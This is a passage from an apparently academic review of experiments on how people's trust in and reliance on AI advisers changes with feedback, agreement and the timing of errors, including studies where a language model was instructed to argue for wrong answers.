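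The model's prediction error was 0.059 when it received a rating every second trial and 0.085 when it received one every 25 trials. Researchers who want more accurate predictions therefore have to interrupt people more often to ask for ratings.

The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang grouped participants by their average trust and by how badly the model predicted their trust, and found three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust gradually and then settled, "oscillators" swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust almost throughout. The label "Bayesian" is generous, because an ideal learner would give successes and failures equal weight and because the group is defined partly by how well the model fits its members. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) reports the same three types among people working with a robot,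 where oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers.

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, repeated the drone task with 130 people, whose average age was 23. Their detector was less accurate, with 62% to 70% of trials correct, but they found the same types. The table gives the average weights for each type and how often people acted on the detector's verdict without looking at the photographs.

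| Type | People | Success weight | Failure weight | Followed without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 42% |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 18% |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 40% |
| Everyone | 130 | 1.64 | 2.57 | 37% |

In Guo and Yang's data, most people gave failures more weight than successes. Participants in the later experiment also did so on average, but mainly because of the 25 disbelievers. The Bayesian decision makers, seven in ten of the participants, gave slightly more weight to successes on average. With this group's average starting totals (232 and 128), one failure would still lower trust by 0.0033, while one success would raise it by 0.0022. The failure has the larger effect only because trust starts above the midpoint of the scale and so has further to fall than to rise. It may therefore be only a minority of people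 who give failures much more weight than successes, at least with a detector whose failures are routine.

The detector was wrong often enough that disbelievers had reason to check it, but checking took time away from steering. They averaged a total score of 963 out of 1,500, compared with 1,082 for the Bayesian decision makers, and were not significantly better at detecting threats. Oscillators followed the detector about as often as Bayesian decision makers did, even though their reported trust swung widely.

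### Updating at half speed, or not at all

Biswas and colleagues measured a narrower attitude than trust in an experiment with 240 people. After each trial, participants estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right. The researchers recruited the participants, U.S. adults with an average age of 42, through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. The "AI" was a script set to be right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning problems and 90% of questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, in random order, and saw the correct answer after every trial.

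Before each task, participants also predicted what they would think of the AI after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. The researchers used these predictions to work out how firmly each person held their opening estimate. Suppose someone starts at 60% and holds that estimate as firmly as if it came from ten earlier trials, which gives A = 6 and B = 4 in the tally model. An ideal learner, who adds 1 to the relevant total, would move to 7/11 (64%) after a success or 6/11 (55%) after a failure. Participants moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as an ideal learner would.

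This average describes few individual responses. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed these trials in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of estimates did not change and 76.4% changed by less than five points. People moved at 0.49 of the ideal rate across all reports, and at 0.95 across only the reports that changed. The second figure isn't evidence that people learn almost ideally once they start to learn, because selecting the reports that changed always makes people look more responsive. But the comparison does show that an average of about half the ideal rate can come from a mixture of no movement and large movements. The small average changes in Yang and colleagues' experiment could also come from a similar mixture.

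A person's belief may change even when their report does not. Someone who thinks in round numbers may leave the slider at 70 until their real estimate approaches 75. Others may tire of adjusting it, which is consistent with movement being more common in the first three trials (about 37%) than later (29% to 33%). But rounding alone should not halve the average rate, because small changes would add up and eventually appear in a later report, although ten trials may be too few for all of them to appear.

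People were more likely to change their estimate of the AI's accuracy when a result was further from it. Yet those who never changed their estimate in 30 trials had seen results about as surprising as everyone else's. Their final estimates missed the AI's true accuracy by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for people who changed theirs at least once, so accurate initial estimates don't explain why they never changed them.

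The reanalysis also tested whether good and bad news changed people's reports at different rates. Biswas and colleagues fitted 13 rules for generating a whole series of reports to 656 ten-trial series. "No change" fitted best in 35.5% of them. A rule with separate rates for good and bad news, which has the same form as Bush and Mosteller's linear rule, came second with 26.1%. The same rule with a single rate fitted best in only 4.3%. These counts favour unequal rates over equal ones, but they don't show that bad news had more effect, because the two-rate rule allows either rate to be larger. The counts are also unreliable, because when the researchers simulated people who followed the two-rate rule, their method identified it correctly only 40% of the time.

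The odds that people changed their trust reports provide more direct evidence. After Biswas and colleagues accounted for the size of the surprise, those odds were about 12% lower after a correct answer from the AI than after a wrong one. The researchers note that this could reflect greater sensitivity to failure, but also coarse reporting or a lack of room to move near the top of the scale. Either way, the effect is much smaller than the threefold difference in raw trust points.

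### Opinions that carry over between tasks

Participants in the multi-task experiment carried part of their estimate from one task to the next. If one person's estimate was 10 points higher than another's at the end of a task, their opening estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. This correlation could partly reflect general optimism, since an optimist would give high estimates for every task even if nothing carried over. The random task order provides better evidence of carryover. People who had just used the AI on a task where it did well started the next task with higher estimates. Once the researchers accounted for closing estimates, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference to opening estimates.

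Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rational updating, because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict, since participants believed they were using the same assistant throughout and might reasonably expect one that was bad at grammar to plan trips badly too. In this experiment, that inference turned out to be wrong. Carry-over is a practical problem for someone measuring p on one kind of decision, because p can change with the AI's performance on another. If the bread manager's software also wrote the staff rota, a muddled rota might lead her to take back some of the bread orders, even though every recent bread forecast had been good.

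### From trust to delegation

The multi-task experiment also compared these ratings with delegation. Participants chose whether to answer each question themselves or let the AI answer, and correct answers earned them a bonus. The odds of letting the AI answer were about 21% higher when belief in the AI was 10 points higher, and about 14% lower when self-confidence was 10 points higher. The two effects are similar enough in size to be consistent with Gao and Lee's rule, which weights trust and self-confidence equally. But they combine differences between people with changes within each person, so they don't show how much more one person would delegate if their own belief rose. Biswas and colleagues also describe the choice differently in their two papers, and it is unclear whether participants saw the AI's answer before choosing.

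Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, separated the two kinds of difference. Their participants were 56 students at the Politecnico di Milano, mostly computer scientists. Each watched seven short videos of everyday activities, making 392 trials in all, and answered a question about the order of events in each. They then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI, although half the participants were shown the correct answers from the dataset. After rating their trust from 0 to 4, they said whether they would reject the AI's help with a similar video in future, use it but check its output, or delegate fully.

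When a student's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a more trusting option were about 15 times as high (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). An increase of that size would raise a 5% chance of choosing full delegation to 44%. However, the questions about trust and delegation appeared one after the other on the same page, so some students may have matched their second answer to their first.

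The counts for each level of trust show how much checking remained.

| Trust rating | Trials | Reject | Use and check | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 53 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 2 | 122 | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| 3 | 153 | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 0% | 58% | 42% |

Rejection becomes less common as trust rises, but full delegation stays rare until trust is high. Even when students rated their trust at 3 or 4, they kept some control in 79% of trials. Across the whole experiment, they delegated fully in 12% of trials and made some use of the AI in 71%. An extra point of trust could therefore raise p a lot or hardly at all, depending on the person's starting level of trust and on whether p includes decisions that they delegate and then check.

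All of these choices were intentions. Nobody handed over a task, so a student who chose full delegation neither saved any work nor suffered from a mistake. In practice, people may stop checking an AI's output once checking takes an hour, or hesitate to delegate when their own grade is at stake, whatever they said they would do.

Intended delegation also rose during the session, while trust showed no matching trend. With trust held constant, each further video multiplied the odds of choosing to delegate more by 1.22, enough to more than triple them from the first video to the seventh. The evidence for this is fairly weak (p = 0.03, or 0.048 after accounting for differences between videos). Chiatti and colleagues suggest that students may have learned the task, grown more comfortable with AI help or become tired. If tired people also hand over more real decisions, the share they delegate can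 rise even if their trust does not. Chiatti and colleagues propose testing this by recording what people hand to an AI, check and take back while they work, but they have not yet done so.

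## Experiments on taking AI advice with and without feedback

In most experiments that measure trust after each success and failure, participants find out immediately whether the machine was right, but people who use AI for their own decisions often don't. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to fix a mortgage rate may wait years to learn if the advice was good, and someone who asks how to word an apology may never learn. Most of the models described above assume that a person knows whether the AI succeeded or failed.

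### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on what happens when people lack this information. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. A pilot group got only 47% of the questions right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

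The adviser was a language model told to argue as persuasively as it could for a chosen answer, true or false. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's first answer in two of the four. In the fifth it always disagreed, and the main measure was how often participants switched to its answer. In the instructions, the researchers called it "an advisor" and warned participants that it might not always be correct.

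The first experiment had 123 psychology students, who were told the right answer after each conversation. The second had 128, who were not told the answer. In both, the fifth question was one the student felt very unsure about.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Followed it in the fifth, with feedback | Followed it in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
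| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, students followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times. With feedback, they followed the adviser that had been wrong less often, but still in 61% of cases. Part of that 61% reflects how unsure they were. Jones and colleagues estimate that students would have changed about 40% of these answers by chance, because someone nearly guessing might pick either option the second time. The 61% is still high, because on a question with two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. Anyone who had fully learned the pattern would have chosen the opposite of its recommendation.

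Because these two experiments took place at different times, their students may have differed. The third experiment therefore randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. To make persuasion harder, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Half the students had conversations as before, while the others saw only a one-line hint giving the AI assistant's answer.

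| Form of advice and record | Followed it in the fifth round, with feedback | Followed it in the fifth round, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right before | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong before | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, always right before | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, always wrong before | 6% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance (p = 0.35), so it isn't evidence that people prefer a bad adviser. The difference between 67% and 21% is much too large to be chance. Feedback made students respond to the adviser's record, but it didn't always help them. Everyone who followed the adviser in the fifth round gave up a correct answer, and students who had watched it be right four times did so about three times as often as those who had watched it be wrong. Relying on an adviser in proportion to its record is sensible on average, but it doesn't protect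 people when a good adviser is wrong.

Jones and colleagues had expected the adviser's record to matter more in conversation, where an adviser can build rapport, but on their main measure they found no clear difference between conversations and hints. Conversation made people more likely to switch overall, but they may have treated the adviser's record much as they would treat a measuring instrument's.

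### AI advisers and human advisers

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Its 263 decision-makers were adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific. Each talked either to a language model or to another participant, and both kinds of adviser had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. All the decision-makers received feedback. In the first four conversations, their advisers were right either every time or half the time.

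Participants ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with an AI and 65% of those with a person. These figures include conversations in which the adviser supported the answer the participant had already given. In the fifth conversation, where every adviser disagreed with the participant, the average across groups was about 71% for AI advisers and 48% for human ones.

An adviser's record mattered much more when the adviser was an AI. In the fifth conversation, participants followed the AI 90% of the time if its record was perfect and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

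This is weak evidence that people prefer machines because they are machines. The instructions didn't identify the adviser as human or AI. Most people who talked to the AI guessed correctly, but those who talked to a person did no better than chance. Participants followed the advice about equally often whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. The experiment mostly compares fluent, well-informed arguments with ones improvised by strangers. The AI's messages were about four times as long. When defending the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. About half the time, the human advisers had to argue against the answer they had first given.

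### A high start leaves little room to rise

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers, lose it when they see errors, and gain only a little more when they see successes. In the first experiment, when the adviser disagreed with the student, reliance on the adviser that was always wrong fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. Reliance on the adviser that was right half the time fell from 77% to 54%, and reliance on the adviser that was always right rose from 80% to 95%. In the fourth experiment, reliance on an AI with a perfect record rose from 83% to 90%, which is not a statistically significant increase.

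This may not contradict a model in which successes and failures have equal weight. Even under the linear rule with equal steps, reliance that starts at 83%, like a high trust rating, has further to fall than to rise.

The first two experiments allow a rough test. Students without feedback followed the adviser about 89% of the time in the fifth conversation, whatever its record, so 89% is a reasonable guess at how often students follow it on such questions before any learning. If each success moves that rate a fixed fraction of the way to 100%, and each failure moves it the same fraction of the way to 0%, a fraction of 9% brings it down to the observed 61% after four failures. The same fraction predicts the rates for the other two groups without further fitting.

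| Adviser's record | Observed, with feedback | Predicted by equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 92% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 77% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 61% (used to set the step) |

Equal steps fit these results well, but the test can't exclude unequal ones. If successes moved reliance only half as far as failures, the predictions for the first two rows would be 91% and 75%. Groups of about forty students are too small to distinguish these from the figures in the table.

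The third experiment is more informative because reliance could rise as well as fall. Among students who had conversations but no feedback, 44% followed the adviser in the fifth round. With feedback, 67% followed an adviser that had always been right and 21% followed one that had always been wrong, a rise and a fall of 23 points each. People can evidently gain trust in an AI adviser when their reliance doesn't start near the maximum.

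The results for hints are harder to explain with equal steps for success and failure. Without feedback, about 17% of students followed the hints. Constant failure lowered this to 6%, but constant success raised it only to 25%. Equal steps large enough to explain the fall would have raised it to about 70%. Failures may therefore count for more than successes when people can judge the source only by its record. A one-line hint may also fail to persuade many people who are 95% sure of their answer, however good its source. Gao and Lee's model, in which high self-confidence holds people back, would predict this second effect.

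The published comparison for the fourth experiment probably understates how much trust people gained. True answers were easier to defend, and advisers defended them in 80% of the first conversations used as the starting point but in only half of the fifth ones. Jones and colleagues also compared the fifth conversation with first conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be right or wrong. Reliance on the AI with a perfect record was 90%, against 74% in those first conversations (p = 0.04). They had not planned this comparison, and another version of it gave a weaker result (p = 0.10).

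So a ceiling could explain most of the pattern even if the upward and downward effects are equally strong. But these calculations treat the share of people who switch as each person's own level of reliance, and five conversations are too few to measure that level. A fall from 89% to 61% could mean that everyone became a little more sceptical, or that some students stopped listening altogether while the rest did not change.

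The setting may also have raised the starting level. Conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and nobody earned more for a correct answer, so students had little reason to argue. The first three samples came from one American university and the fourth from Prolific. All the conversations took place in a single sitting, so the experiments can't show whether trust builds over months of good advice, or whether people who lose it regain it by the next week.

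### Rejecting an answer without blaming the adviser

Students without feedback could sometimes tell when the adviser was wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when it disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. These were mostly questions they felt sure about. But the students who kept rejecting its false answers did not become more sceptical of the adviser, and in the fifth conversation they followed it about as often as everyone else.

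Participants had reason not to blame the adviser whenever they confidently disagreed with it. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A participant who treated every disagreement on these questions as the adviser's mistake would have blamed a perfect adviser on nearly half of them. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

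Their opinions did change a little. In the second experiment, students rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often the adviser had been wrong. The always-right adviser scored 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, although students followed the two equally often. In the first experiment, students given feedback rated an always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, but still followed it on 61% of final questions. Researchers would have detected these doubts sooner by using a questionnaire than by recording the students' choices.

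Participants were worse at judging why the adviser was wrong. Those who had learned that it was wrong every time rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). People who see only a series of wrong answers may find it hard to tell whether an AI is misleading them or failing.

Missing feedback is easy to add to the linear rule. If a person learns the outcome of only a share f of decisions, picked at random, then

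drift = f × (push − pull)

When feedback is less frequent, the person approaches the same balance point more slowly. With steps of 10%, covering half the distance takes about seven results, or about seventy decisions if feedback comes after one in ten. Without feedback (f = 0), reliance stays where it started, as it did in the second experiment.

However, feedback is seldom random. The bread manager sees the leftover loaves but may not notice the customers who found the shelves empty, so she will count most over-orders as failures and some under-orders as successes. If people instead hear about every failure but only half the successes, they will seem to react more strongly to failure than they do. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and the manager uses equal steps for successes and failures. With this feedback, she settles at 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, instead of 0.9.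 A researcher who knew the software's true record and assumed that she did too would conclude that she gave failures double weight.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

People who can't check an AI's answers can still notice whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied this in three randomised experiments before chatbots were in common use. When people knew nothing about a model's performance, how much they relied on it depended on how often it agreed with them. This effect changed once they saw the model's overall performance. The effect of agreement in cases where people felt confident also depended on how confident they were when they disagreed with the model.

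Whether agreement is a good guide depends on the person's own ability. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the person is right with probability q, the AI is right with probability A, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

chance of agreement = qA + (1 − q)(1 − A)

Suppose the manager only has to decide each morning whether to bake more or less than the day before, and she is right 80% of the time. Software that is right 90% of the time will agree with her on 74% of mornings, and software that is right 60% of the time will agree on 56%, so she could tell the two apart by counting agreements for long enough. If she is right only half the time, both will agree with her on half the mornings, and counting won't help. If she is right 40% of the time, the better software will agree with her on 42% of mornings and the worse on 48%, so she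 will prefer the worse one. Agreement is also misleading when people and machines tend to make the same mistakes.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues correspond to the middle case. Students were wrong on two of the first four questions, and every adviser agreed with them on two of the four, including the adviser that was always right and the one that was always wrong. Students who judged advisers by agreement would therefore have rated those two the same, as the students without feedback nearly did. Jones and colleagues designed the experiments this way because Pescetelli and Yeung had found in 2021 that people could recognise better advisers without feedback, apparently by noticing which ones confidently agreed with them.

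The finding that people learn nothing without feedback may therefore not hold when they know the subject fairly well. An experienced baker could notice that software keeps recommending absurd orders. But people often consult an AI because they don't know the answer, and then they can learn little about its accuracy from whether it agrees with them.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) examined agreement in a less artificial setting by organising 24 quiz matches in which 23 experienced human players teamed up with 16 AI systems. On some questions, an AI could buzz in and answer by itself unless its team had muted it, which is delegation in the sense used here. On other questions, the human players took advice from the AI. They agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

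The players got some feedback, because they could see whether an AI's buzzed answers were right. But when taking advice, they had no way of knowing which of the answers in front of them was correct. Teams rarely went wrong, missing 3.7% of opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer and accepting misleading advice in 1.5%. But when a team started with a wrong answer and one of its AI teammates repeated it, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 60.7% of the time.

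Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but it could also be a sensible use of weak evidence. A team in this position had two votes for its answer and one against, and when humans and AI disagreed, picking an answer by the AI systems' confidence scores was hardly better than chance. To show bias, researchers would have to compare these teams with people who saw the same three answers but had not given any of them. If those people also chose the majority answer about 60% of the time, the players' attachment to their own first answer would not explain the result.

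Feedback clearly affected delegation in the same matches. Teams were less likely to mute an AI that had recently been accurate, and eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates on. One team immediately asked to mute an AI after it buzzed in early with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence, when the answer was Christ. Gor and colleagues calculate that 73% of muting decisions came too late. But their ideal policy uses advance knowledge of every question and AI answer, so a team that waits for evidence will usually look late by comparison. Muting lasted for the rest of the game, so players could not resume delegating to an AI when it would have done better.

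### Forty explanations, thirty of them misleading

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) report in *When AI Persuades* that trust fell slowly during a long series of wrong answers. Their 205 participants, recruited from an American university and a website for paid online work, each saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong and came with misleading explanations. The published procedure doesn't mention telling participants which answers were right. Their average trust in the answers, rated from 1 to 7, fell from 4.9 at the beginning to 4.5 near the end.

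This result differs from that of the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which students without feedback kept following a bad adviser, but the two groups had different evidence for judging the advice. The students met at most four wrong answers before the final question and could question the adviser, which replied with further arguments. Fan and colleagues' participants saw thirty wrong answers with fixed explanations and could only compare each one with what they already knew. On easy questions, this was enough for them to rate wrong answers much lower than right ones (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. The two experiments also used different measures, and the students' ratings had shifted a little even though their choices had not.

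The decline was small, and the misleading explanations may not have caused it. The statistical model estimates a fall of 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the session. Sessions took 45 minutes on average, and tired participants might give lower ratings whatever they read. A second group that saw mostly correct answers would have shown whether fatigue caused the decline, but the study had none.

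Participants' experience with one question also had almost no effect on their rating of the next. They gave ratings 0.37 points higher when the current answer was right than when it was wrong, but whether the previous answer had been right made a difference of only 0.01 points. If trust accumulated, each experience should affect the next rating. These participants seem mostly to have judged each explanation separately, as did the students who rejected false answers without downgrading the adviser.

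Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell to nearly 2 after ten detected deceptions in a row and rose above 5.8 after ten questions without one. This is weak evidence that these experiences changed people's trust, because a deception counted as detected whenever the participant gave a trust rating of 3 or less. Someone who has just given ten low ratings in a row probably tends to give low ratings and will probably give another, so the result would appear even if nobody's trust ever changed.

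Participants' general trust in AI changed little overall. Between the start and the end of the study, 10.1% went from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", while 10.9% went the other way. Most of the others did not change their answer.

### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey argued in *Algorithm aversion* (2015) that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithm outperforms a human. If they were right, distrust would lower delegation much more than trust would raise it.

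Four years later, Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in experiments such as the one with the stranger's photograph. The two findings are compatible, since people could prefer an algorithm they know nothing about and still turn against it once they see it fail. In his survey of experiments, Irlenbusch treats aversion and appreciation as dependent on the situation and rejects the idea that people generally lean toward either.

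The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues supports part of the original claim. A mixed record reduced reliance much more when the adviser was an AI, which suggests that participants penalised AI advisers more for errors. But they still followed the AI with the mixed record at least as often as a human with the same record, so they did not come to prefer human advisers. The larger drop for AI may also have arisen because human advisers argued so poorly that being right did little to increase reliance on them.

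Trust ratings collected after each outcome show a similar pattern, dropping after a failure but generally staying well above the bottom of the scale. Both kinds of experiment differ from the original work by Dietvorst and colleagues, which studied whether people choose an algorithm or a human to make a forecast. Participants in the newer studies chose between an adviser's answer and their own on each question, and could return to the adviser on the next question without penalty.

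Reviewers of this research have often found that aversion is strongest for moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech (2026) tested this in *Trusting machines with morality*, which reports two experiments with 5,639 people in total. Participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children, and the researchers paid out one donation in ten. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision to an AI in some groups and to another participant in others. They delegated significantly more often to the AI.

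These participants knew they would not learn the outcome if they delegated, so they never saw the AI make a choice they disliked. The result doesn't show what they would do after seeing one, but it is evidence against a general reluctance to give moral decisions to machines.

Hüholt and Szech attribute the result mainly to a wish to avoid responsibility. They found that people rated an AI's ability to make moral decisions more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly when the donation was real. Participants had no new information about the AI to justify a higher rating. They may have raised their opinion of it to excuse a choice they already wanted to make. In survey data, such people would show both high trust and high delegation, and a model in which trust causes delegation would reverse cause and effect.

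## Experiments on the timing of errors and the recovery of reliance

Two people can see an AI make the same number of mistakes at different times. Suppose the bread manager and a colleague at another branch both use the forecasting software for ten mornings. It fails only on the first two mornings for the manager and only on the last two for her colleague. If people only count successes and failures, as in Guo and Yang's tally model, the two end up trusting the software equally. If recent events count for more, as in the linear rule, the colleague ends up trusting it less, but if first impressions last, the manager ends up trusting it less.

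### What each rule predicts

The table shows trust under each rule when both people start at 0.80. The first two rules have the same settings as in the earlier examples. The tally starts with totals of 8 and 2 and gives failures triple weight, and the linear rule uses steps of 10% up and 30% down. The last row is a tally in which the first two mornings count three times as much as later ones.

| Rule | Final trust, failures first | Final trust, failures last | Average trust, failures first | Average trust, failures last |
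|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Linear rule | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Tally with a lasting first impression | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.86 |

Researchers can tell the three rules apart by final trust, but not by average trust over the ten mornings. The average is lower under every rule when the failures come first, because the manager spends the other eight mornings regaining trust, while her colleague has eight good mornings before the first failure. Researchers who average repeated ratings will therefore find that early errors do more harm, even if first impressions have no lasting effect.

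In the plain tally, the first failure immediately lowers the manager's trust by 0.18 and her colleague's by only 0.13, because the colleague has already had eight good mornings. Under the linear rule, the manager's trust falls by 0.24 and the colleague's by 0.27, because the colleague's trust was higher before the failure.

Early errors can also have a lasting effect because someone who stops using a machine may never see it improve, as in Gao and Lee's model. This can happen even if people give early errors no extra weight. A persistent drop in reliance is therefore good evidence of a lasting first impression only if people keep seeing what the AI does.

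### Do first impressions last?

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, came close to running this test. They showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label from a supposed AI classifier and highlighting that was meant to explain it. Some participants saw the 19 right labels first, and others saw the 21 wrong ones first. About half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the rest were novices. Everyone had to judge the labels for themselves and rate their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

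Among the people with entomology training, average trust was significantly higher when the right labels came first. All three rules predict this difference because trust was averaged over eight ratings. After the last photograph, trained participants who had seen the right labels first also gave higher estimates of the classifier's accuracy than those who had seen the wrong ones first, although both groups had seen the same 40 labels. A plain tally predicts equal estimates, and a rule that favours recent events predicts the opposite difference, so this result favours a lasting first impression. On the trust questionnaire at the end, the effect of order across all participants fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

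Trust began low among the trained participants who saw the wrong labels first, and it rose only slightly, even though the last 19 labels were all correct. Under the linear rule with 10% steps, 19 successes in a row would raise trust from 0 to 0.86. Afterwards, only 8 of these 27 people said their trust had risen. Eleven said they had never trusted the classifier, and five said their trust had fallen while it was improving. One noticed that the classifier had got much better but wrote that "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous".

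These people may have misjudged the later labels rather than remembered the early errors too well. Someone who has just caught 21 mistakes has reason to doubt the next label for an unfamiliar butterfly, even when it is right. Feedback would make that doubt harder to maintain. The novices trusted the classifier whatever the order, presumably because they could not spot its errors. Jones and colleagues likewise found that an adviser's record mattered only when people received feedback.

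Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, spread the test over three sessions, two days apart. In each session, 201 people searched twice among twelve houses, only one of which met all the requirements. They earned a 25 pence bonus for finding it. They could search by hand or press a button to see a suggestion from an "intelligent system", then check its details before submitting it. The system was either always right or always wrong within a session, and eight groups covered every possible sequence.

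People for whom the system was accurate only in the first of three sessions reported more trust than people for whom it was accurate only in the last (p = 0.013). Tolmeijer and colleagues take this as evidence that first impressions matter. But the comparison averages trust over all three sessions, so people who simply kept a running tally of the system's accuracy would show the same gap. When the system was accurate in two of the three sessions, the order of the sessions made no significant difference.

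Comparing how often people requested help is fairer, because they pressed the button before seeing the suggestion for that search. By the start of the third session, some people had seen a good session followed by a bad one, and others the reverse. The table combines the published figures for groups that had the same first two sessions.

| First two sessions | People | Asked for help, first search of session 1 | Asked for help, first search of session 3 |
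|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, accurate | 51 | 73% | 75% |
| Accurate, inaccurate | 50 | 70% | 58% |
| Inaccurate, accurate | 52 | 69% | 65% |
| Inaccurate, inaccurate | 48 | 63% | 48% |

Requests for help rose with the number of accurate sessions, as they would if people kept a tally. The difference between the two middle rows, 58% against 65%, slightly suggests that recent events count for more, but it could easily be chance. The measure is noisy, since the share asking for help already ranged from 54% to 85% across the eight groups before anyone had seen a suggestion. Still, there is no sign that a bad first session did more lasting harm than a bad second one.

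People whose system was inaccurate in the first session and accurate in the next two recovered well. Their trust rose after the second session and again after the third, although Tolmeijer and colleagues had predicted no significant recovery. On the last search, 69% of them asked for help, the same share as in the group whose system had always been accurate. Of those who asked, 72% submitted the suggestion, compared with 89% in the always-accurate group, but these two figures are each based on only about eighteen people. Participants could check the suggestions, so acceptance also depended heavily on the suggestion itself. Across all groups, they submitted 62% of suggestions in accurate sessions and 15% in inaccurate ones.

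### Late errors after a good record

Legal judgments are harder to check than house listings. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2023) had participants estimate jail terms for 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with AI advice. Trust was higher in the group advised by an accurate model than in the group advised by an inaccurate one. Every rule predicts this, because the second group saw more errors.

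Their next experiment varied when the errors came. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice from an algorithm that performed well apart from occasional errors. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, then recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it recovered too. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people build up trust while a system does well and then tolerate an occasional mistake.

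This fits the tally, in which a good record reduces the effect of later failures. It fits the linear rule less well, because under that rule a late failure should immediately lower reliance at least as much as an early one. Reliance also recovered, which is evidence against a permanent first impression. But the evidence is weaker than it may look, because a significant fall after early errors and a non-significant one after late errors do not by themselves show that the two falls differed in size. Late errors also leave fewer cases for observing recovery.

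*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments in which a substantial error by a predictive algorithm caused a large and lasting drop in reliance if people had just started using the algorithm. A late error caused a smaller, temporary drop. When people had more control over how to use the predictions, the timing of the error made no significant difference.

Control might matter because it lets people rely on an algorithm partially. If the bread manager can only accept the software's order or place her own, she may abandon it after two bad mornings, but if she can subtract ten loaves from its forecast, she may keep using it and benefit from its good days. This would explain why early errors had a temporary effect in the legal experiment, where people gave their own estimate before and after the advice. The size of the errors could also explain it, because the legal experiment used incidental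 errors and the other study used a substantial one.

First impressions may also fade as people get used to a system. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation from Eindhoven, includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks. Across its studies, it concludes that some early experiences anchored people's behaviour, so they temporarily relied too much or too little on the AI, and that growing familiarity made them more tolerant of errors, which may not always be appropriate.

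### Where stated trust and reliance come apart

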